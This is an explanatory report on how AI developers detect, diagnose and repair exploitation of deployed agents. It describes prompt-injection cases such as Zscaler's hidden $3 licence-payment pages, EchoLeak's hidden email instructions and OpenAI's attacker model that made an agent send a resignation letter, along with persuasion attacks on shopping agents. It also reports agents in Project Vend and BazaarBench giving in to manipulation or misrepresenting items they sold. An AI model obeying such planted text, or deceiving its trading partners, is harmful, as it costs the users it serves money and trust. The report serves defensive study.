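# How AI developers learn from the exploitation of their deployed agents

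## What is fleet-wide learning, and what problem does it answer?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a shop, sending messages or making a payment. The company that develops an agent usually runs many copies of one model at once, each working for a different user. Together, these copies make up the fleet. An episode is one copy's run from the user's instruction to the finished task. Most copies keep no memory of an episode once it ends, so the next user gets the same model in the same starting state.

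AI agents deal with people, firms and other AI agents whose interests differ from those of the agents' users. Such a counterparty exploits an agent when it gains by steering the agent into a choice that is bad for the agent's user. Each successful exploitation is an incident. In fleet-wide learning, the developer gathers incidents from its whole fleet of deployed agents and repairs every copy it can reach. A repair is any change meant to stop an exploit, such as a filter, a permission rule, new instructions or retraining.

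An agent can also lose money with nobody steering it. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a forum essay about rational choice, likewise distinguishes an agent that hurts itself by picking a worse option from one that is exploited, meaning that someone else gains from its loss.

### The money pump and the victim without a memory

The money pump is a standard example of exploitation in decision theory. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. If it starts with A, an exploiter can offer it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent now holds A again and has paid $3, although every swap looked like an improvement. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson illustrates this with a dean, three contracts and a victim who becomes the dean's "private cash dispenser".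 Philosophers conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, because they can lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two cases by how often the exploiter can repeat the exploit. A strong money pump puts both sides back where they started, so the exploiter can repeat it until the victim runs out of cash or changes preferences. Armstrong shows that an agent with otherwise orderly preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive (if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C). This follows because a strong pump is a chain of preferences that loops back to its beginning.

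A weak money pump works on agents that violate a different axiom, independence. This axiom requires that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers it when the same chance of some third thing is mixed into both. The exploiter sells the victim a swap before a lottery draw and reverses it afterwards. Nobody can undo the draw, so the exploiter can collect only once per lottery.

A commenter under Armstrong's post argued that even if a victim would "catch on after a round or two" and stop talking to the exploiter, other exploiters could take over. A group of them could spread the trades over years, so the victim would need some way to check whether it was losing money in general, regardless of who it traded with. Another commenter guessed that strong pumps hardly exist among individuals, because people learn quickly, and that the place to look for them was in institutions, as regulatory loopholes.

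Both remarks assume that the victim remembers. The formal arguments do not, and another forum post, Dalcy's *Money Pump Arguments assume Memoryless Agents. Isn't this Unrealistic?*, objects to this. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. That person could survey the whole sequence of offers, choose an ending in which they have not paid for nothing, and stick to the plan even where a single step goes against their taste. Gustafsson does consider "sophisticated" agents, which look ahead by reasoning backwards from the last offer, but a modified pump still works on them if their preferences form a cycle. An assumption called decision-tree separability rules out Dalcy's plan. Under this assumption, whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on how the agent got there.

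Dalcy finds this very restrictive, and the replies to the post disagreed with each other. One conceded that the assumption is unrealistic but said the field has agreed on nothing better. Another held that memory only changes a toy problem and leaves open whether to model the agent as having a preference ordering at all. A third rejected separability outright.

The assumption is unrealistic for people, but it is close to how a fleet of deployed agents works. Within an episode, a copy can look back over the conversation and refuse a fourth swap. But it has no memory of earlier episodes, so what happened to another copy yesterday can't affect its choice today unless someone outside supplies that information.

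Suppose every copy catches on after a single cycle. The exploiter takes $3, ends the conversation and opens another with a different user's agent, which has the same preferences and no record of the first encounter. Repeating the trick on ten thousand copies takes $30,000, while a human victim who quits after two cycles loses $6. The exploiter doesn't need accomplices, since no copy recognises someone who has already tricked another copy. The limit on weak pumps also loosens, because each new copy can bring a new lottery.

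Copies of one model share their parameters and often most of their instructions, so a trick that works on one copy is more likely to work on the others than a con tried on ten thousand different people. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 report on a shop run by one of its Claude models, raises the concern that agents built on similar models may "go wrong for similar reasons". Each user loses only $3 and has little reason to complain, so only someone who can look at many episodes together would find the $30,000 problem.

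Real models probably do not have a neat A-B-C cycle. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of what they have instead. The study required models to state each choice with a single token (the unit of text a model produces) and treated their raw scores for the options on a menu as utilities, which matches a standard economic model of choice. The models responded to economic content like textbook rational agents, but their choices also shifted with economically irrelevant features of the menu.

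That is enough for an exploiter. Armstrong sets aside people who prefer A to B under one wording and B to A under another, because anyone can certainly pump them. The study also found that the main failures are not fixed properties of the base model, so they may be repairable. Whether a long run of repairs would produce coherent preferences (ones that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity) is a much harder question. Measuring single-token answers also doesn't establish how a model chooses after deliberating.

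### The four steps of the loop

The developer can supply the memory that the copies lack. Doing so takes four steps, and the money pump shows what each involves.

The developer first has to notice that something is wrong, for instance that many agents finish an episode holding what they began with and $3 less. It then has to diagnose the cause. The agents' preferences may really be cyclic, one way of describing C may make it look better than A, or the agent may have no running total of what it has spent. The developer then has to repair the fault. It could retrain the model to remove the cycle, or add a rule that stops the agent from paying to get back an item it gave up earlier in the same episode. Finally, it has to distribute the repair to the copies. The exposure window runs from the first successful use of the exploit until the repair reaches the affected copies, so a delay at any step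 lengthens it.

Repairs differ in how much they cover. A filter that recognises one exploiter's sales script stops only that script, while the rule against buying back one's own goods stops every version of the cycle, whatever the wording or number of items. An exploit family is a set of exploits that one repair can stop. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) bases its mathematics on this idea: if the developer has at least a one-in-ten chance per round of discovering some member of a family, and the repair then covers the whole family, the family stays open for at most ten rounds on average. A large family may still stay open for a long time if its members rarely turn up.

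How an improvement reaches users depends on who runs the model. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can change what every user gets. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights (the numbers that training produces). The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

Two other kinds of learning are easy to confuse with this loop. The first is learning by a single agent. An agent may grow suspicious halfway through a negotiation, but it normally loses the lesson when the episode ends. Some agents keep notes between episodes, but these protect only the user they work for. The second is a reputation system, in which agents may warn one another about particular counterparties through shared records. These records identify exploiters but don't fix the weakness they exploited. Repairing the weakness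 also protects against exploiters nobody has identified.

### Hijacking and bad bargains

Exploiters can get at an agent in two rather different ways, and researchers have studied one of them far more than the other.

The well-studied kind of exploitation is hijacking, which attackers carry out mainly through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. A language model takes in its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions that came from the page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public attack competition. In one example, an attacker planted a fake developer's note in a product page, claiming that part of the page was broken and urging the agent to select a 3-pack instead of the 1-pack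 the user wanted. In this case, the agent kept to the user's request.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found that hidden instructions succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of cases, depending on the set-up. It tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions and approval rules. On one of the benchmark's measures of stable execution, changing the harness shifted the score by about 1 point with GPT-5 and by 19 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who tests only the bare model will therefore misjudge the product. These results also mean that developers can repair an agent without changing the model.

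In a bad bargain, an agent that is still trying to serve its user agrees to something it should have refused. The counterparty brings this about without planting instructions, by arguing, flattering, framing the options cleverly or exploiting an inconsistency in the agent's preferences, as in a money pump.

The boundary between ordinary persuasion and hijacking is not sharp. *AgentLAB* (2026) describes attacks that planted persuasive text in search results and product pages without changing the shopping task. Agents that were almost perfectly frugal without the planted text moved to options two to three times as expensive. In one example, the agent chose a $49.99 item over the cheapest, at $13.71, after reading attacker-planted advertising copy such as "Athletes choose premium". Outright hijacking can also use ordinary persuasion. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark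 for Web Agents* (2025) sorted successful injections by the principle of human persuasion they used, and found that social proof (everyone else does this) accounted for 18.1% and appeals to consistency for 17.9%.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested the same agents against both hijacking and persuasion into bad bargains. Simulated businesses put manipulative text in their own descriptions, using either prompt injection or psychological tactics such as appeals to authority and fear of missing out. The stronger models of the time mostly resisted the psychological tactics, although a strong injection had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Weaker models fell for both. An agent's score against one sort of attack is therefore a poor guide to its score against the other, at least for stronger models. The stronger models' resistance to persuasion is limited reassurance, because text in a business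 listing is a milder test than a manipulator who can haggle or come back the next day with a better story.

Defences against prompt injection may not carry over either. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) manipulates price-setting agents without any command, through the formatting and order of market figures and the commentary around them. Whether defences against prompt injection help there "requires separate evaluation", according to the paper. Many of those defences try to keep the agent from treating outside text as instructions, but a bad bargain contains no instruction to catch, and a buyer's agent has to listen to the seller to do its job.

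The structure of the problem carries over from hijackings to bad bargains, because copies without memory repeat both as readily, and a fix reaches them the same way. The success rates for hijacking do not carry over, and a bad bargain is probably harder to notice, because the agent has still bought roughly what the user wanted, but at a worse price, whereas a hijacked agent does something its user never asked for.

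Anthropic saw a version of this in *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace in its San Francisco office where Claude agents bargained on behalf of employees, both buyers and sellers. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the stronger model (Opus) earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People with the weaker model did not clearly detect their disadvantage. A loss of that size is easy to miss, though tough bargaining is not in itself exploitation, because the weaker side may still have been glad of the deal.

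### A shop that could not say no

The best-documented real case of bad bargains is the shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It ran for so long that the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so it kept notes. These gave it more memory than most deployed copies have.

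The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but employees talked it into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, though nobody gained from that mistake. One employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced the end of discount codes, but its notes did not keep it from offering them again within days.

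Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and changed much of the harness. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, track customers with software, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes. Anthropic also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive to impose discipline. It did not train a model specially for the job or add new defences against manipulation.

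Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Those figures overstate the improvement, though. Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved in spite of Seymour, its chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

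The remaining failures were familiar. Staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, then treated the naming as an election and declared a member of staff head of the business. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 American law forbids it.

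By then the employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, and Anthropic looked for new adversaries. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reported that it lent a machine to Joanna Stern and her colleagues at the Wall Street Journal and let them try the set-ups from both phases. According to the Journal's account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". Some of the drop in incidents at the San Francisco office had come from employees losing interest, but a developer that counted only the incidents there could easily have credited the whole drop to its repairs.

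## How does a developer find out that its agents are being exploited?

An agent that has lost its user's money will usually report that it completed the task, so the developer has to learn of the loss some other way. It can monitor its agents' traffic, listen to users' complaints, pay outsiders to report exploits and read what independent researchers publish. In a few cases the law also requires a report. Developers also run automated attackers against their own agents, but these find weaknesses rather than past incidents.

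### Monitoring traffic

A monitor is software that reads episodes (the user's request, the pages the agent opened, the actions it took) and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It covers more episodes than any other channel and doesn't depend on a user noticing anything. Its main problem is that incidents are rare.

Suppose exploiters succeed in 1 episode in 100,000, and a detector catches 90% of these incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other episodes. In a million episodes, the detector would catch 9 of the 10 incidents and wrongly flag about 1,000 other episodes, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged transcripts, on average, to find one incident, which at ten minutes each is nearly 19 hours of work. Catching all 10 incidents would raise the share of real alarms only to about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead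 would raise it to about 8%.

Pooling alarms across users works much better, because the 9 true alarms may involve the same website, wording or recipient account if one exploiter caused them all. Suppose the agents visited 10,000 websites equally often. The false alarms would then average 0.1 per site, and four or more would land on the same site by chance only about once in every 26 million episodes. A developer that reviewed only sites with at least four alarms would therefore see almost no false leads, and would still review the exploiter's site if all nine true alarms involved it.

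Real false alarms are less evenly spread than in this example. A busy shop with a clumsy checkout page might trigger the detector hundreds of times, so the developer would have to compare each site's alarms with its traffic and usual alarm rate. The exploiter can also use many sites. If the 9 incidents happen on 9 different sites, each of those sites has one alarm, as do around 950 innocent ones. The developer would then need to group alarms by something harder to vary, perhaps the receiving account. A developer with a smaller fleet that runs only 100,000 episodes expects a single incident, so it would have nothing to group.

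Some experimental evidence supports pooling weak signals across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated traffic, this caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than judging each transcript alone, though the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The attackers in that study were users, whereas users are the victims when agents are exploited, so the developer has to look for what their counterparties have in common.

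Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups real conversations in a similar way. Claude extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then clusters similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each cluster. Analysts normally see the clusters but not the conversations. The tool exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation in the network broke Anthropic's rules.

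### Traffic the developer cannot read

The privacy protections in such a tool make rare incidents harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Clio discards small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Nine or ten incidents in a million episodes would fall below that threshold. At that rate, it would take about 5 million episodes to produce 50 incidents, and all of them would have to end up in the same cluster. They may well not, because an exploited shopping trip has the same topic as thousands of ordinary ones.

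How much staff can see also depends on why they are looking. For research and product analysis, Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio extracts only general patterns and leaves out private details. For safety enforcement, Anthropic says authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the individual accounts behind it. This access is much more useful for finding exploits, but only when the cluster looks suspicious.

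Lowering the threshold would make rare patterns visible but weaken privacy. Annamalai and colleagues planted chats in a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted, even with the threshold in place. Anthropic reported in 2026 that outside auditors had failed to re-identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker like theirs. While that dispute is unresolved, a developer seems unlikely to lower the threshold to catch $3 losses.

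Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts and outputs, so it can't examine that traffic later. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its safety investigations also ran Clio on part of its first-party API traffic (requests that other companies' software sends directly to Anthropic), but excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with such contracts. A zero-retention contract can still allow a filter to check an episode while it runs. But pooling compares today's episode with last week's, which the developer no longer has. Unless the contract lets the developer keep at least a bare record of each alarm, it can use only the detector whose alarms are 99% false.

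Many companies use a developer's model through another company's cloud, such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. The cloud company runs the servers and holds the logs, so the developer sees only what its contract with the cloud company provides. If an exploiter's victims use three different services, each service holds only part of the evidence. Even on its own service, a developer that supplies only the model may see the agent's text without learning whether a payment went through or the user later got a refund. The developer sees nothing from copies of its model that people download and run themselves.

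Privacy law limits what data a developer can collect and how long it can keep it. An agent's transcript can contain a home address, a prescription or a bank balance, and European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it for that purpose. A developer can argue that detecting fraud is a legitimate purpose, but it can't keep every transcript indefinitely in case a pattern appears.

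### Complaints from users

User complaints contain information that a transcript lacks, such as whether a parcel arrived, what was in it and whether the purchase made sense. When a loss is large or bizarre, a complaint may well be the fastest way for the developer to find out about it.

Users may never report a small loss. Developers can partly make up for this by watching what users do after the agent acts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes measuring how soon users manually cancel or reverse an agent's action. If users keep reversing actions soon after they happen, the automation is probably misfiring or being exploited. This method needs no complaint form and little reading of private text, but it still requires users to notice that something is wrong.

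A developer should not expect users to complain when an agent gets them a worse deal, because they may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office marketplace where Claude agents bargained for employees, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for the stronger and 4.06 for the weaker on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the markets that mixed the two, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. They answered after Anthropic had shown them the results of all four versions of the market, a comparison ordinary customers don't get to make.

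### Losses that look like ordinary deals

A poor bargain gives a monitor no hidden instructions or payment to a stranger to find, only a price that may be perfectly plausible.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such bargains cost. Nine models negotiated with one another as buyers and sellers over 50 products, sampled from a set of 100 that included electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

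The researchers measured the disadvantage of a weaker agent in the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, bargaining against itself. When a weaker model replaced it on one side, that model paid 1.1% to 2.1% more as the buyer or took in 7% to 14% less as the seller. These models are old and the size of the gaps may have changed, but a buyer who overpays by 2% has no reason to suspect anything.

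One of the failures in the study was exploitation in the full sense. Some buyer agents paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had a large budget. Zhu and colleagues read the conversations and found that this often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. Many buyers revealed it, although they were instructed not to unless necessary, and the seller then made offers close to that amount. A developer could catch this with a simple rule that compares the final price with the retail price, but the rule would miss a buyer that overpays slightly and stays below retail.

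Pooling can help here too, at least in principle. Suppose the prices agents pay for comparable goods typically vary by 10% around the average, and one seller has found a trick that adds 2%. No single deal would look odd, but the developer could compare averages. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, it would need roughly 400 deals with that seller and 400 comparable deals with others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large fleet can supply that many for a popular product, though probably not for used bikes or houses. A higher average also doesn't prove exploitation, since the seller may offer faster delivery or a better warranty.

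A developer can misread more than prices. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which the software recorded each item's true owner and condition. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents on a single model. They then copied each market's final state and let a tested model take over the same 20 agents for another seven days. The tested agents received ordinary instructions, extra targets with deadlines, or orders to cheat other traders. Testing five models in three markets under each of these three conditions took 45 runs.

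| Average across the five tested models | Ordinary instructions | Orders to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agreed deals that completed although the item was unavailable or its condition overstated | 15.4% | 33.4% |
| Simulated weekly earnings per tested agent | $20 | $33 |
| All agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed | 86% | 83% |

The share of bad deals more than doubled (from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4), while the completion rate fell by only three percentage points. The completion rate is an obvious figure for a marketplace or developer to watch, but in this experiment it was nearly useless for detecting the increase in bad deals.

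Wang and colleagues also rescored the deals, assuming that an inspection before the buyer confirmed would expose the fault and lead the buyer to refuse the item. The completion rate was then 70% under ordinary instructions and 56% under orders to cheat, a gap that would be easy to notice. The extra earnings from cheating also almost vanished ($18.18 a week against $17.65). So the developer most needs information about what the buyer actually received, which isn't in the agent's transcript.

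The simulation probably exaggerates how well the cheating would stay hidden, because it contains no human buyers. Most of the extra money came from items the sellers never had, and a person who pays for a vacuum cleaner that never arrives will complain, though only days later, which lengthens the exposure window. Someone who buys a "like new" phone that is only in good condition may never complain.

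The 15.4% under ordinary instructions, however, occurred without anyone telling the sellers to cheat. All five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers. Adding targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107, again without any instruction to break the rules. A developer can therefore infer from a cluster of bad deals that something is wrong, but not that someone is exploiting its agents.

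When one developer supplies the agents on both sides of a sale, the seller's transcripts may reveal more than the victim's. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition 72 times under ordinary instructions and 1,025 times when told to cheat. But this would not work for every model. GPT-5.4-mini tried to list items it did not own 22 times under each set of instructions, so those attempts did not show whether its user had told it to cheat.

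### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty program, a developer pays outsiders to report weaknesses. This can reveal an exploit before anyone has used it against a real user, but the program is limited to the kinds of weakness the developer is willing to pay for.

In March 2026, OpenAI started a safety bounty that covers prompt injection by third parties if it makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold sensibly screens out flukes, but it also excludes attacks that rarely work and can still be profitable at scale. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time and earns $3 per success would bring in $30,000 over a million attempts.

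OpenAI's programme rewards reports of issues "leading to material harm", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's reviewers must judge whether a $3 loss counts as material when it happens to thousands of people. A report that a seller simply talked an agent into a poor price has an even weaker case, because there may be no hijacking to reproduce.

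### Outside researchers and the $3 licence

Independent researchers choose what to study and can search the open web without the developer's permission. In 2026 the security company Zscaler found two sets of websites with hidden instructions for AI agents, including instructions on one set to make small payments.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a payment scam that posed as documentation for a Python software library. The site's operators filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding error would find it. Text hidden from human visitors told the agent that the error came from a missing licence and instructed it to buy one for $3. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet address. After a crypto payment, the site produced a fake key. The page also showed the payment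 request to human visitors. Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-sharing service GitHub, which had 10 repositories that linked to similar sites.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the operators chose sums of $1 to $5 deliberately, because they would be too small to trigger fraud alerts or make users suspicious and would fit within agents' typical spending limits. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the weaknesses of every detection channel discussed so far. The sums are too small to prompt a complaint or a payment alarm, and each victim's transcript shows a routine purchase during a coding task.

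Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. The test used one general prompt and one custom harness, so it doesn't measure how often deployed products would pay.

The second set of instructions was on a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and was meant to make agents recommend the fake as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the official site to compare. Without the official address, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A developer that tested its agents only with the official site available would have concluded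 that they had no problem.

Zscaler did not find a confirmed victim. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the address may have been used in earlier attacks. The wallet can't rule out victims either, because card payments would not show up there. Zscaler still writes of "measurable real-world impact", based on its sandbox tests. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, includes an AI-generated summary stating that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, which Zscaler's report does not establish.

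Outside researchers can find a malicious site, but they usually can't see which agents it exploited. Developers can see what their agents did, but need to know which sites to look for. Zscaler published the web addresses and the wallet address, so any developer with stored transcripts could search them for agents that visited the sites or paid. That search avoids most of the base-rate problem because it looks for specific addresses rather than anything unusual.

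Developers could also give outside researchers more access to their data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports on a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies through Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's August 2026 appendix lists them as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These researchers work with aggregated patterns, so they could miss a rare exploit for the same reason that Anthropic's own analysts do.

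### Reports required by law

Legal reporting duties cover the least of this exploitation, because legislators wrote them for disasters. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents. A company that uses a high-risk system must also tell the provider about a serious incident, so a developer can learn of incidents it didn't know about. But an ordinary shopping agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The definition also sets no minimum sum for harm to property and leaves unclear whether thousands of $3 losses add up to one serious harm.

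California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Financial damage meets the threshold for catastrophic risk only if it exceeds $1 billion from a single incident. A scam that takes $3 from each user would need more than 333 million victims to reach that threshold, and even then the developer could report the losses only if it knew about them.

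## What can a developer change after an incident, and how quickly?

After discovering an exploit, a developer can change anything from one line in a blocklist to the model itself. In the licence scam that Zscaler found, a fake documentation page contained instructions for coding agents to pay $3 to clear an error. The table lists repairs a developer could make in response, roughly from quickest to slowest.

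| Repair | Effect on the licence scam | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the site or the wallet address | Stops payments through that site or to that wallet | The scammers can register new ones |
| Add a filter for the hidden text | Stops other pages that use similar wording | Blocks some honest pages |
| Give the model new instructions | Tells every copy not to buy a licence just because a web page demands it | The model may ignore them, or refuse licences the user needs |
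| Change a permission in the harness | Makes the agent ask the user before any payment | Interrupts honest purchases too |
| Retrain a classifier (a separate model that scores pages or actions as suspicious) | Can catch reworded versions | Needs examples, and raises false alarms |
| Retrain the agent's model | Can teach it to disregard such demands wherever they appear | Training and testing, and possible changes in unrelated behaviour |
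| Wait for the next model generation | Can build in resistance from an earlier stage of training | Leaves users exposed in the meantime |

All these changes reach users automatically if the developer hosts the whole agent. But companies that build products on a developer's model often set their software to use a specific version, so they get a retrained model only when they choose to switch. The harness of a coding agent often runs on the user's computer, where a new permission rule arrives as a software update.

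Those updates can be very frequent. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises a 2026 report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracked, seven released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. For projects like these, most of the delay after an incident probably comes before the release.

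### Hours, days and months

Blocking one item, such as a malicious package, can take about an hour after the first complaint. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first complaint arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. For a second package, telnyx, which Datadog Security Labs attributes to the same campaign, the first complaint arrived after 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes later. In both cases, about half the exposure time passed before anyone complained.

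A developer can also change a model's instructions within hours, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Nobody was exploiting the fault, but both the fault and the repair reached the whole fleet. By OpenAI's account, the update had reached all users by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

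OpenAI could act quickly because it still had a version without the fault. An exploit often works on the previous model too, so the developer has no safe version to restore and has to build a new defence.

Fixing a weakness in a deployed agent can take months. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's emails and documents. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Copilot would read it in the background, collect sensitive data from internal files and hide where the instructions had come from. Aim called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and needed five months in all.

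Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that the fix had taken a very long time for such a flaw. It was slow partly because the weakness was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Customers did not need to do anything once Microsoft had updated its products, so most of the delay was in diagnosis and repair, not distribution. Microsoft also said that no customers had been affected. Even if that is correct, an attacker who had found the flaw in January could have had months to use it.

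Limiting an agent's permissions can stop an attack like EchoLeak even if nothing recognises the malicious email. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Help Net Security describes, an agent that works without human approval may have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Copilot had all three, and removing one would have blocked this attack route however the attacker worded the email. But removing one makes the assistant less useful, and keeping all three means more requests for approval. The rule helps less against bad deals, because an agent with no access to private data satisfies it and can still agree to a terrible price.

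Permissions can also create openings for attackers. The coding tool Cursor had a list of harmless commands that its agent could run without asking. Attackers could tamper with the agent's working environment so that a listed command ran their code without anyone's approval.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

Retraining the model can protect against more variants of an exploit, but the developer needs many examples of successful attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company produces these examples for the agent in its Atlas browser.

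OpenAI trains a language model to attack the agent. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as an email with hidden instructions, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on a task where it would encounter the email, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can see where the agent hesitated or refused, and revise the email several times before finalizing it. OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

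One attack from this process planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on such attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had rolled out a version trained this way to all Atlas users. The company also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the instructions it gives the model and the safeguards around the model.

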